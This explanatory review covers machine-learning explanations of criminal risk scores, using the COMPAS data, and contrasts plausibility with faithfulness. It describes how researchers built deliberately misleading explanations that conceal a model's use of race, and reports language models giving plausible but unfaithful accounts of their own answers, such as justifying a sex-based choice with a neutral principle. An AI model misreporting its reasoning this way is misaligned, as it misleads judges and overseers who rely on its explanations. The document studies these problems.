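# Whether people accept machine-learning explanations of criminal risk predictions, and whether those explanations are faithful

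## Criminal risk scores, explanations of them, and the terms used to judge explanations

A criminal risk score is an estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Judges, probation officers and parole boards in the United States and several other countries consult these scores. A statistical tool computes them from facts about the person, such as age, criminal record and sometimes employment. When the tool is a complex machine-learning model, people can't tell from the score alone why it is high or low, so researchers have written software that generates explanations. Whether people find an explanation convincing is a separate question from whether it describes the model correctly.

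### What a risk score predicts, and who sees it

There are hundreds of criminal risk assessment tools. To build most of them, developers pick factors that correlate with the outcome in past records, give each factor points according to the strength of the correlation, and add up the points, as Bao, Zhou and colleagues describe in *It's COMPASlicated*. Courts and agencies use the total when they decide on bail, pretrial release, sentences, probation and parole. According to Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, the tools are used most heavily in bail, parole and social services, and play only a minor role in sentencing. About a third of US counties use them for pretrial decisions, according to Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*. The judge usually makes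 the final decision, although Kentucky has released some low-risk defendants automatically. When judges are free to depart from a score, an explanation of the score may affect whether they do.

Recidivism means reoffending, but nobody observes all crime, so most tools predict a new arrest or conviction within a fixed period. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often violent offences recorded by police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016 led to an arrest. Averaged over the states, the share was 29% for rape and 73% for murder. For simple assault, it was 26% in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville, both in Tennessee. Differences in how police agencies report their data may account for some of this variation, but on these figures someone who commits a simple assault in Memphis is about half as likely to be recorded as a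 recidivist as someone who does so in or around Nashville.

The error is also systematic. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because each offence there was more likely to end in an arrest. A model trained on arrests will still give that person the higher score, which is correct as a forecast of arrests. Racial differences in arrest rates also depend on the offence. Fogliato's team found that police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders for assault and robbery, largely because arrest rates were lower in places with more Black offenders. The research they cite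 on drug and traffic offences suggests the opposite, so no single correction would fix both errors. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law paper, blames the human decision to use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending.

Missed court dates raise a similar problem. Officials often call missing court "flight risk", but Bao and colleagues point out that people also miss hearings because of work shifts and transport problems. So an explanation can be entirely right about why a model gave someone a high score even if the score predicts poorly what that person will do.

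### The COMPAS data

Most experiments on explanations of risk scores use one set of records, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. It contains the criminal histories and COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, now Equivant. Broward County officials use it mainly to decide whether to hold or release people before trial.

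For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained scores for all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court and jail records. For 7,214 of these people, it built a file meant to cover two years of follow-up. Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Its best-known finding was that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend by that definition as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

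These records contain much less information than COMPAS uses. The COMPAS survey has more than 130 questions (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*), whereas the published files give age, sex, race, the current charge and counts of earlier offences. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of such data, repeats Northpointe's objection that the records omit several of the tool's risk factors. Researchers who want to test explanations therefore tend to train a small model of their own on the records, and their participants see explanations of that model rather than of COMPAS.

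ProPublica also made a mistake in the two-year file. Among people it had followed for less than two years, it dropped those without a new arrest but kept those with one. Barenstein found that the file has 998 recidivists too many and put the true two-year recidivism rate at 36.2%, rather than the file's 45.1%. The mistake has little effect on the error rates above, but it matters for judging how good a model is. Someone who predicted "no new arrest" for every defendant would be right 55% of the time in ProPublica's file and 64% in the corrected one. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports 67.1% accuracy for a simple model trained on the uncorrected data, which is hard to judge without these baselines.

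A measure called AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on how common recidivism is. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a model on 6,159 defendants with six inputs: age, number of prior convictions, juvenile felony charges, juvenile misdemeanour charges, type of offence, and whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour. They left out race and gender, as real tools normally do. The model's AUC was 0.68, so it ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round. They consider that comparable to COMPAS, and ProPublica got 0.66 from a closely related measure of the COMPAS scores. Northpointe itself quotes a rule of thumb that values from 0.60 to 0.70 indicate low to moderate accuracy, so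 people who follow such a model will often be wrong, with or without an explanation.

### One prediction, explained three ways

Take an invented defendant, Cole. He is 22, has three prior convictions and no juvenile record, and faces a felony charge for stealing a car. A model with the same six inputs as Ibrahim's puts his chance of a new arrest at 66%, which the screen shows as 7 out of 10, and anything above 5 counts as high risk. The average defendant stands at 45%. (All these figures are made up.) Here are three explanations a judge might see next to the 7:

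- A feature attribution: age 22, +12 points; three prior convictions, +9; felony charge, +4; no juvenile felonies, −2; no juvenile misdemeanours, −1; type of offence, −1.
- A counterfactual explanation: with one prior conviction in place of three, Cole would have scored 5 or lower. At age 31, with everything else the same, he would also have scored 5 or lower.
- A rule list: if the defendant is 18 to 20, predict a new arrest; otherwise, if he is 21 to 23 with two or three priors, predict a new arrest; otherwise, if he has more than three priors, predict a new arrest; otherwise, predict none.

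Each of these is a post hoc explanation here, meaning that a separate method produced it after somebody had built the model.

The attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. SHAP, the method Ibrahim's team used, measures this against the model's average output, so the six numbers add up to the 21 points between Cole's 66% and the average 45%. LIME, another common method, changes the inputs and records how the prediction changes. A judge can see from the list that age counted for more than the convictions, but not what it would have taken for Cole to score 5, or whether three convictions would add the same 9 points for a man of 50, since a model may weight a record differently at different ages. Designers also choose how much to show. In Ibrahim's experiment, one group saw every input in order of importance, and another saw only the strongest input in each direction.

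A counterfactual explanation lists changes to the inputs that would have reversed the prediction. Defendants plausibly ask what would have changed the result, and the answer can immediately reveal a troubling input. Dodge's team showed some participants the sentence "Changing this person's race changes the prediction", which readers can understand without knowing statistics. But most predictions could be reversed in many different ways, and the reader sees only a few of them. Ibrahim's team showed three per defendant, and for one group they allowed only age, prior convictions and the felony or misdemeanour label to vary, so no other input could appear as a reason. Cole's counterfactual does not show how much the felony charge mattered. It also gives him nothing to act on, because he cannot undo a conviction or turn 31 before his hearing.

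A rule list covers the whole model instead of one person. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits, which for Cole is the one for ages 21 to 23. Anybody can apply the list to the next defendant too, and see that a 24-year-old with three priors gets a different answer. The list doesn't show degree, so a man at 51% and a man at 95% both come out as "new arrest". A short list that stands in for a more complicated model may also disagree with that model on some defendants. Cole's list adapts one that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) learned from the COMPAS data in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. The first rule in their list applied only to men. Their list is itself the model that makes the prediction, so there is no other model for it to disagree with, and they report that such lists predict about as accurately as COMPAS.

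### What the terms mean

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model uses to reach its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing software, and it applies to risk scores with little change.

An attribution can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose Cole's model has a seventh input, his postcode, which accounts for most of the difference between his score and the average. A postcode can be a proxy feature, meaning a permitted input that correlates with a prohibited one, such as race, and can stand in for it. Leaving race out of a tool may therefore not remove bias; *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes this point about existing instruments. An attribution that still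 puts Cole's age and three convictions at the top is plausible, because most people would expect a young man with a record to be at higher risk, but it is unfaithful because the postcode had a larger effect. An attribution can also be faithful but implausible. Through some quirk of the Broward records, a model might predict lower risk for people with juvenile misdemeanours. An attribution might then correctly report that Cole's clean juvenile record raised his score, but most readers would assume this was a software error.

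Fidelity is the share of cases in which a simplified explanatory model gives the same output as the model it explains. The term applies to the rule list because the list makes its own predictions. A list that never mentions postcode could still match the model on 95 out of 100 defendants if people in the postcodes that raise the score also tend to be young and have long records. Such a list has high fidelity but low faithfulness. Researchers use matching outputs as one test of faithfulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the test assumes two models with the same predictions reach them in the same way, which is not true of this list and the model. A list can also name the right inputs and still lose fidelity, for instance by ending the age band at 23 when the model's estimates drop only at 25. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to speak of degrees of faithfulness because an explanation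 only approximates the model and so always loses something.

The remaining terms describe what people say and do. Acceptance is a person's stated agreement that an explanation is reasonable, fair or sufficient. A judge may be convinced that Cole's age drove his score and still not accept age as a fair reason to hold him. A hurried clerk may tick "sufficient" under an explanation he partly doubts.

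Trust is a person's stated willingness to depend on the model, so it can fall while acceptance of the explanation rises. For example, the judge may accept the explanation of Cole's 7, notice from it that the model uses only six facts about him, and decide to depend on the model less. Ibrahim and colleagues hold that an explanation should produce trust that matches the model's performance, which would be rather limited trust for an AUC of 0.68.

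Reliance is following the model's prediction in one's own decision. Suppose the judge would have rated Cole 4 out of 10 from the case file alone. If she sees the model's score of 7 and writes down 7, she has relied on the model, even if she later says in a survey that she distrusts such tools. If she says she trusts the model but still writes 4 because Cole's employer spoke for him at the hearing, she has trust without reliance. Researchers can measure reliance by how far her rating moves from 4 towards 7.

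Overreliance is following the model's prediction when it is wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can persuade a judge just as well as a bad explanation can. Overreliance is hard to detect in a real court because, if the judge detains Cole, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Experimenters avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes. They still need a convention for when a prediction counts as wrong, because one man who is not arrested again does not refute a risk of 66%. If Cole is arrested again, the judge who wrote 7 relied on the model but did not overrely on it.

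Jacovi and Goldberg use the example of a judge to show the danger of confusing plausibility with faithfulness. The judge sees a model's prediction of recidivism with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" in this case, because the explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences. They add that researchers who do not state whether they claim plausibility or faithfulness may misinform users who do not know how the technology works internally.

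Jacovi and Goldberg don't develop the argument further, but the example of Cole's postcode suggests how it would go. An absurd explanation would at least make the judge suspicious, but a convincing one gives her no reason to look further. She therefore cites his age and convictions when she detains him, his lawyer disputes the convictions, and the postcode never comes up in court. How often this would happen depends on how strongly convincing explanations influence people. Jacovi and Goldberg did not test that, so the caution of their "may" seems about right.

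They also conclude from this distinction that researchers should not evaluate faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Even if a thousand readers rated the explanation of Cole's score, their ratings would measure its plausibility, however carefully the researchers worded the question.

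## Why a convincing explanation can misdescribe the model

Facts about defendants are often correlated. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that criminal history and age correlate with race in all of her group's datasets. Because of such correlations, an explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions while listing inputs that the model never uses. Readers are unlikely to notice the error when the listed inputs are the ones they expected.

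### Correlated inputs

Take an invented model and 1,000 invented defendants. The model has one input, a feature G that the law prohibits, such as membership of a racial group. It flags everyone with G as high risk and nobody else. The court's records also show who has prior arrests (P), and the two features usually coincide:

| | Prior arrests (P) | No prior arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Has G (model predicts high risk) | 385 | 15 |
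| Lacks G (model predicts low risk) | 15 | 585 |

An analyst who has only the records and the model's outputs proposes the rule "high risk if the defendant has prior arrests". The rule matches the model for 970 of the 1,000 defendants (385 + 585), so its fidelity is 97%. Most people would also find it reasonable. But deleting the prior arrests of all 400 people who have them and running the model again changes no predictions, while switching G instead changes all 1,000.

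The 97% also applies only to these 1,000 people. In another county, where P and G coincide for 600 people in 1,000, the same rule would not match the same model's predictions for the other 400.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity, meaning that it agrees with the model in every case, can still be likely to win trust for a model that people would reject if they saw how it worked. Their proof constructs a single case in which every person has two numbers, one permitted as an input and one prohibited, and the two are always equal. The model predicts 1 if the prohibited number is zero or more, and the explanation predicts 1 if the permitted number is zero or more, so they agree about everybody although they have no input in common. The claim about trust assumes that people trust a model if its explanation includes the features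 they want, omits those they object to, and matches the model closely enough.

That theorem shows only that such a case can exist, and real inputs are almost never perfectly correlated. A second theorem covers the more realistic situation. It uses three quantities, each a share of cases:

- how often the best readable explanation, free to use any input, disagrees with the model (say 2%)
- how often the best model built without the prohibited inputs disagrees with the original (say 3%)
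- how much fidelity an explanation of that restricted model loses if it must look acceptable to users (say 1%).

The theorem counts the middle quantity twice, so these invented figures add up to 2 + 6 + 1 = 9%. If users tolerate 10% disagreement, there is a misleading explanation that looks acceptable to them.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also built one from real records of about 32,000 US defendants released on bail, with 37 features for each. They made a model that used race and gender, then had software search for if-then rules that would match it without including either. The rules agreed with the model on 98.2% of the defendants set aside for testing, and most of the law students who saw them said they would deploy the model. Since the researchers set out to mislead, this shows how easy it is to produce such an explanation, not how often ordinary software does so. But ordinary software could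 produce one unintentionally, because a search for short rules with high fidelity provides little basis for choosing G over P when the choice affects 30 cases in 1,000.

### Testing an explanation against the model

The clerk's procedure, changing an input and running the model again, is the basis of a common family of faithfulness tests. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called erasure. The researcher removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and expects the prediction to change, or removes the lowest-ranked inputs and expects it to stay the same. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes without the high-ranked inputs, and sufficiency measures how well those inputs alone reproduce it. Researchers can also check that two defendants with nearly the same record and score get nearly the same explanation. This check is better at catching bad explanations than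 at confirming good ones, because confirmation would require a huge number of comparisons.

Erasure is hard to apply to a risk score. The explanation for Cole, the invented 22-year-old with three prior convictions, ranked his age first. A researcher testing that explanation can't just delete his age. She has to substitute another one, and the result depends on whether she picks 30 or 60. The test also assumes that each input contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. If the model gives three convictions more weight at 22 than at 45, changing Cole's age also changes how much his convictions contribute, so neither input has a single correct figure. The researcher must also be able to run the model. ProPublica had only the scores that COMPAS had already given to real people, so it could not change a defendant's details and get a new score.

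Another approach checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, designed such a test for language models that explain their own answers. The model answers a question about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second person from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features. An observer, here another language model, predicts the model's answer for the second person, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they gain 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30%.

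Mayne and colleagues take the second person from real data because artificial changes can produce people who make no sense, such as patients with medically inconsistent records. But when inputs are correlated, real data may contain few people who can show which input the model uses. Among the 1,000 defendants above, nearly everyone with prior arrests also has G. An observer who had read "high risk if the defendant has prior arrests" would therefore predict the model's output correctly for almost all of them, and the explanation would score well despite listing the wrong input. Only the 30 people with one feature and not the other could reveal the error. A good score is therefore decent evidence that an explanation helps people predict the model's output within the same population, but much weaker evidence about which inputs the model uses. A tester who cares about prohibited inputs has to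 find those 30 people or invent more like them.

None of these tests measures whether the explanation looks right, because an explanation can look equally right whether or not it is true of the model. Suppose a second model flags the same defendants by prior arrests instead of by G. If raters see the explanation "high risk because of prior arrests" for each model, they will rate it the same both times because the words are the same, but it is true only of the second model. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin and colleagues, 2023) makes the general version of this argument ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). A plausibility rating depends on the explanation and on what people already believe, so once the explanation is fixed, the rating gives no further information about the model. Replacing the raters with a reference explanation written by an expert doesn't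 help, because the expert writes down what a model ought to use, and a model that gets a case wrong may have used something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that better decisions by users don't prove that explanations are faithful either. They imagine software that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. In court, the software might show "three prior convictions" next to correct predictions and "case number ends in 4" next to incorrect ones. Judges would learn to disregard predictions with odd explanations and would decide better, even though none of the explanations described how the model worked. Real software has no information about which predictions are wrong. But if its explanations tend to look even slightly better when the model is right, users will benefit a little for the same reason.

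### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin recommends that high-stakes decisions use models people can read directly, instead of opaque models with explanations attached. She reasons that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a judge can't tell whether the case in front of her is among the other 10%.

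An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still cite the wrong inputs. In Rudin's example, which is the reverse of the one with G, a recidivism model uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, an explanation method could produce the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule might match the model's outputs fairly well, but it would falsely imply that the model uses race. Rudin proposes calling such rules "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they describe how outputs vary with inputs rather than how the model computes them.

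She thinks that ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. She says the journalists fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after controlling for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If its scores fall steeply with age among the young and then level off, a straight line will fit badly, and race may account for some of the error in the linear model because it correlates with age. COMPAS might then not depend on race except through such correlations.

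This is a good objection to any claim about what COMPAS computes, but it does not affect ProPublica's best-known finding. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black people as medium or high risk about twice as often as white people. That finding compares scores with later arrests, so it holds whether or not race is an input. A tool that never receives anyone's race can still make this kind of error more often for one group, and people can argue about whether that is fair without knowing the formula.

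Rudin also has practical complaints about COMPAS. Its survey is long, which makes typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130-odd answers and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 5% for a tool with five items. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they could see that the charge was missing if the model were readable.

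A points table is an example of what she means. A machine-learning program called RiskSLIM produced the table below, which predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested within three years of release. The last column applies it to Cole, assuming that he leaves prison at 22 with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, and that three is too few to reach the higher threshold.

| Item | Points | Cole |
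|---|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 | +1 |
| Prior arrests at or above a second, higher threshold | +1 | 0 |
| Prior arrests for local ordinance violations | +1 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** |

Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%, so Cole's total of 2 gives a risk of 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. His risk would drop to 50.0% at age 25, when he would lose the point for youth, or if a court struck two of his three arrests from the record. This explanation is faithful because the table is the whole calculation. Cole's lawyer can check it by hand and be sure that no hidden factor, such as his postcode, affects the result.

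Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful, well-defined features, where she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. Criminal records are data of this kind, and the rule list of Angelino and colleagues is about as accurate as COMPAS, so the evidence for her claim is fairly strong for the sort of tool that courts use now. She also says she has never come across a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model, but this broader claim reflects the experience of one researcher who specialises in building readable ones.

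Jacovi and Goldberg object that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing models that assigns weights to words. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. This concern matters little for a five-line sum, but more for larger systems that a vendor describes as readable. A faithful table can also be unfair, because prior arrests partly reflect where police patrol, though a lawyer can at least see that input in the table and challenge it.

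COMPAS is opaque for commercial reasons more than technical ones. Rudin infers from its documentation that the model would be readable if Northpointe published it, but publishing it would give away the company's product. She proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task.

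### Whether explanations should aim to convince

Researchers who develop explanation methods often treat plausibility as a mark of quality. Jin and colleagues cite a review of 312 papers that proposed new methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, the most common of the review's twelve criteria. The usual reasons for valuing plausibility are that plausible explanations are easier to understand and that a sensible explanation suggests a sound prediction.

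Jin and colleagues argue against making plausibility a goal, even if explanations are already reasonably faithful. They assume that people accept a prediction more readily when its explanation is convincing. They prove that if explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, a person using the model can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a judge is right 60% of the time whenever she decides for herself. If she accepts half of the model's predictions regardless of whether they are correct, she will be right 65% of the time. More convincing explanations would lead her to accept more predictions, but her accuracy could rise only to 70%, which the court could get by letting the model decide. She can be more accurate than the model only if she accepts its correct predictions more often than its incorrect ones.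 If she accepted 80% of the correct predictions and 30% of the incorrect ones, she would be right 77% of the time.

For recidivism, an explanation's plausibility seems to be a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. Cole's explanation lists his youth and his convictions whether or not the police later arrest him, so it looks equally sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong. Jin and colleagues had earlier found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions in two medical imaging tasks. They propose using plausibility only as an intermediate measurement. For example, a researcher could check whether implausible explanations tend to accompany wrong or biased predictions. If so, an implausible explanation could serve as a warning.

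Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object on ethical grounds to building explanation systems for plausibility. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, whereas such a system is built to persuade. They describe a system in which one part selects words from a film review and another judges the review from those words alone. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose the selecting part has learned to treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review, but has also learned from human examples to select words that seem more acceptable as reasons. It passes on "disappointed", and the judging part predicts a negative review. A reader would think the system had innocently misinterpreted "disappointed", although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii"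 would have reversed the result. A risk tool could in principle base its prediction on a postcode in the same way, while showing a prior conviction as the reason.

The explanation in this example counts as faithful by that field's usual standard, because the judging part received only the selected word. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is not sufficient either, and that an explanation must also work in the way its readers assume. To test whether existing systems might break this condition, they tried to predict the systems' decisions from the position of the highlighting alone. For one system, on one set of film reviews, they were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the system used the positions, but nothing in its design prevented it from doing so.

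An explanation can still be both plausible and faithful. If a model relies on what people expect it to rely on, a faithful description of it will also be plausible. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the two properties in explanations written by language models, on two tasks that involve reasoning about sentences. The paper advises caution because the sample was small and the plausibility ratings came from a language model, GPT-4o, rather than people. The comparison was also between models, and larger ones tended to do better. That is encouraging about larger models, but it doesn't show whether the more convincing of two explanations for the same prediction is the more faithful one.

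Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask researchers to measure when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be adequate for some models and tasks but not others, or only for some parts of the data, such as defendants with ordinary records but not those with rare combinations of age and history. This partly answers Rudin, who argues that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time. But her objection still applies if faithfulness is measured only as an average, because a court would need to know how faithful the explanation is for the defendant being sentenced. Jacovi and Goldberg leave how to measure that to future research.

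### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain their own predictions fluently, which makes the gap between plausibility and faithfulness more pressing. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that such explanations are plausible by default. Developers train the models on human writing and then adjust them towards answers that human raters prefer. This training rewards explanations that sound coherent to people, but doesn't directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. In one example, somebody asks whether a sentence about a footballer is plausible, then asks again with only the order of the two answer options swapped. The model changes its answer and gives a new justification about football. The examples come from GPT-3.5, a much older model. The researchers conclude that legal and medical uses require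 faithfulness, while a plausible explanation may serve a student learning arithmetic better than a description of what the model computed.

Mayne and colleagues provide the most systematic recent evidence, which is more favourable. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour, achieving between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Some of the shortfall arose because models sometimes answer the same question differently, which no explanation could predict, but this accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models checked.

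Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and those from unrelated models scored 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But another model could supply most of what observers learned without any access to the model it was explaining.

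In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The explanation sounded reasonable but didn't mention sex, which had determined the choice. This does not seem to be the general pattern, though. When models predicted people's incomes, differences in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while differences in race, sex and age had almost no effect.

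None of the seven datasets concerns recidivism, although the income questions resemble criminal risk assessment in that each gives a short profile and asks for a yes-or-no prediction. The scores are also averages, and Mayne and colleagues caution that averages may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. That caution arguably applies to a judge deciding whether to detain one person.

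Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues are more sceptical in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), an opinion paper whose first author works partly at a Netherlands Police laboratory. They describe language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but "questionably faithful", and argue that a model has no access to the process that generated its answer. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations counts somewhat against that last point. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the tests of faithfulness. A language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the removed words mattered. It may also keep its answer after all the relevant words are deleted, because it falls back on what it learned in training, though they accept that this would itself be a sign of an unfaithful explanation.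 Citing two other 2026 studies, they report that people often find these explanations persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.

They propose using language models for other jobs, such as setting out arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh, or putting the output of a more faithful method into plain words. The second job would be useful for risk scores, because few judges want to read a column of numbers. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the language model may omit parts of that output or add causes that it doesn't contain, and they want the text verified in a separate step. For Cole, "age 22, +12 points" could become "his youth makes him impulsive". Many readers would find the sentence more convincing than the number, but the risk model has no input for impulsiveness.

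## How studies measure agreement, trust and reliance

To test how people respond to explanations, researchers usually collect one of five kinds of answer. Here they are, with an invented question for each:

| What researchers collect | Sample question | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| A rating | "How fair is this explanation, from 1 to 5?" | Acceptance |
| A deployment choice | "Should courts use this model, yes or no?" | Trust |
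| A ranking of inputs | "Which facts about the defendant matter most?" | How far a person's beliefs match the model |
| A prediction made with the model's prediction in view | "The model predicts a new arrest. What do you predict?" | Agreement |
| Predictions before and after seeing the model's | "What do you predict? Now that you have seen the model's prediction, what is your final answer?" | Reliance |

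These answers are evidence of how plausible participants find an explanation, though some of that evidence is quite indirect. None of them measures faithfulness, because participants usually cannot check the explanation against the model.

### Ratings and deployment choices

A rating is the most direct evidence of an explanation's plausibility, but it depends on how researchers word the question. Someone might rate the explanation of Cole's score as useful but unfair, and averaging the two ratings would hide that difference.

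Ibrahim and colleagues had participants rate the algorithm's accuracy and fairness, on five-point scales, only after making 30 risk estimates. Such ratings concern the model as a whole, so researchers can't tell from them which of the 30 explanations participants found convincing. The ratings may also be unrelated to the model's quality. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found no association between how accurate and fair participants rated a risk score and how accurate and fair it actually was, though those participants saw the score without an explanation.

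Researchers can ask participants to decide whether to deploy a model, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did with law students, which requires a commitment rather than an opinion. If people say yes after reading an explanation and no without it, the explanation was plausible enough to win their trust. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a participant who reads "high risk because of race" may reject the model because she finds the explanation convincing. Her answer also depends on what she thinks courts would do without the model, since a mediocre model may seem acceptable compared with a careless judge.

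Researchers who build the model themselves, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did, can tell when an explanation has misled people into approving the model. But they know the explanation is unfaithful before they recruit anyone, so the participants' answers show only that it persuaded them.

### Comparing people's beliefs with the model

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked participants which features they found important for predicting recidivism, and used a statistic called Spearman correlation in judging whether they had identified the computationally important ones. Spearman correlation compares two rankings. Suppose a researcher ranks five inputs by their effect on a model's predictions, and a participant ranks the same inputs by how much she thinks they matter:

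| Input | Rank in the model | Participant's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Prior convictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Felony or misdemeanour | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Type of offence | 5 | 2 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18. With n inputs and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which is 1 − 108/120 = 0.1 here. Identical rankings would give 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0, so this participant's ranking of the inputs is almost unrelated to the model's.

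Of the five measures, only this one compares participants' answers with the model's inputs. It doesn't measure faithfulness, because it leaves the explanation out of the comparison. A participant could score 1 by ignoring a bad explanation and guessing well. Another could score 0.1 after reading a perfectly faithful explanation, if she took "matter" to mean "matter for whether people reoffend" and disagreed with the model about that. The researcher must also have ranked the model's inputs correctly, which requires a separate test on the model.

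The measure does give some indication of whether people will find a faithful explanation plausible. Such an explanation will probably look sensible to them if their rankings are close to the model's before they see any explanation, and odd if the rankings are far apart, as in the table.

### Rejecting the prediction instead of the explanation

Suppose a participant reads that Cole scored 7 because he is 22 and has three convictions, and she rates the explanation 2 out of 5. She may think these are poor reasons, or she may have already decided that Cole was harmless, in which case no explanation of a 7 would have satisfied her. Someone who had already decided that he was dangerous might rate the same explanation 5 without reading it closely.

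Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Riveiro and Thill in which people found counterfactual explanations appropriate when the model's output matched their expectations. When the output did not match, they found neither counterfactual nor factual explanations appropriate.

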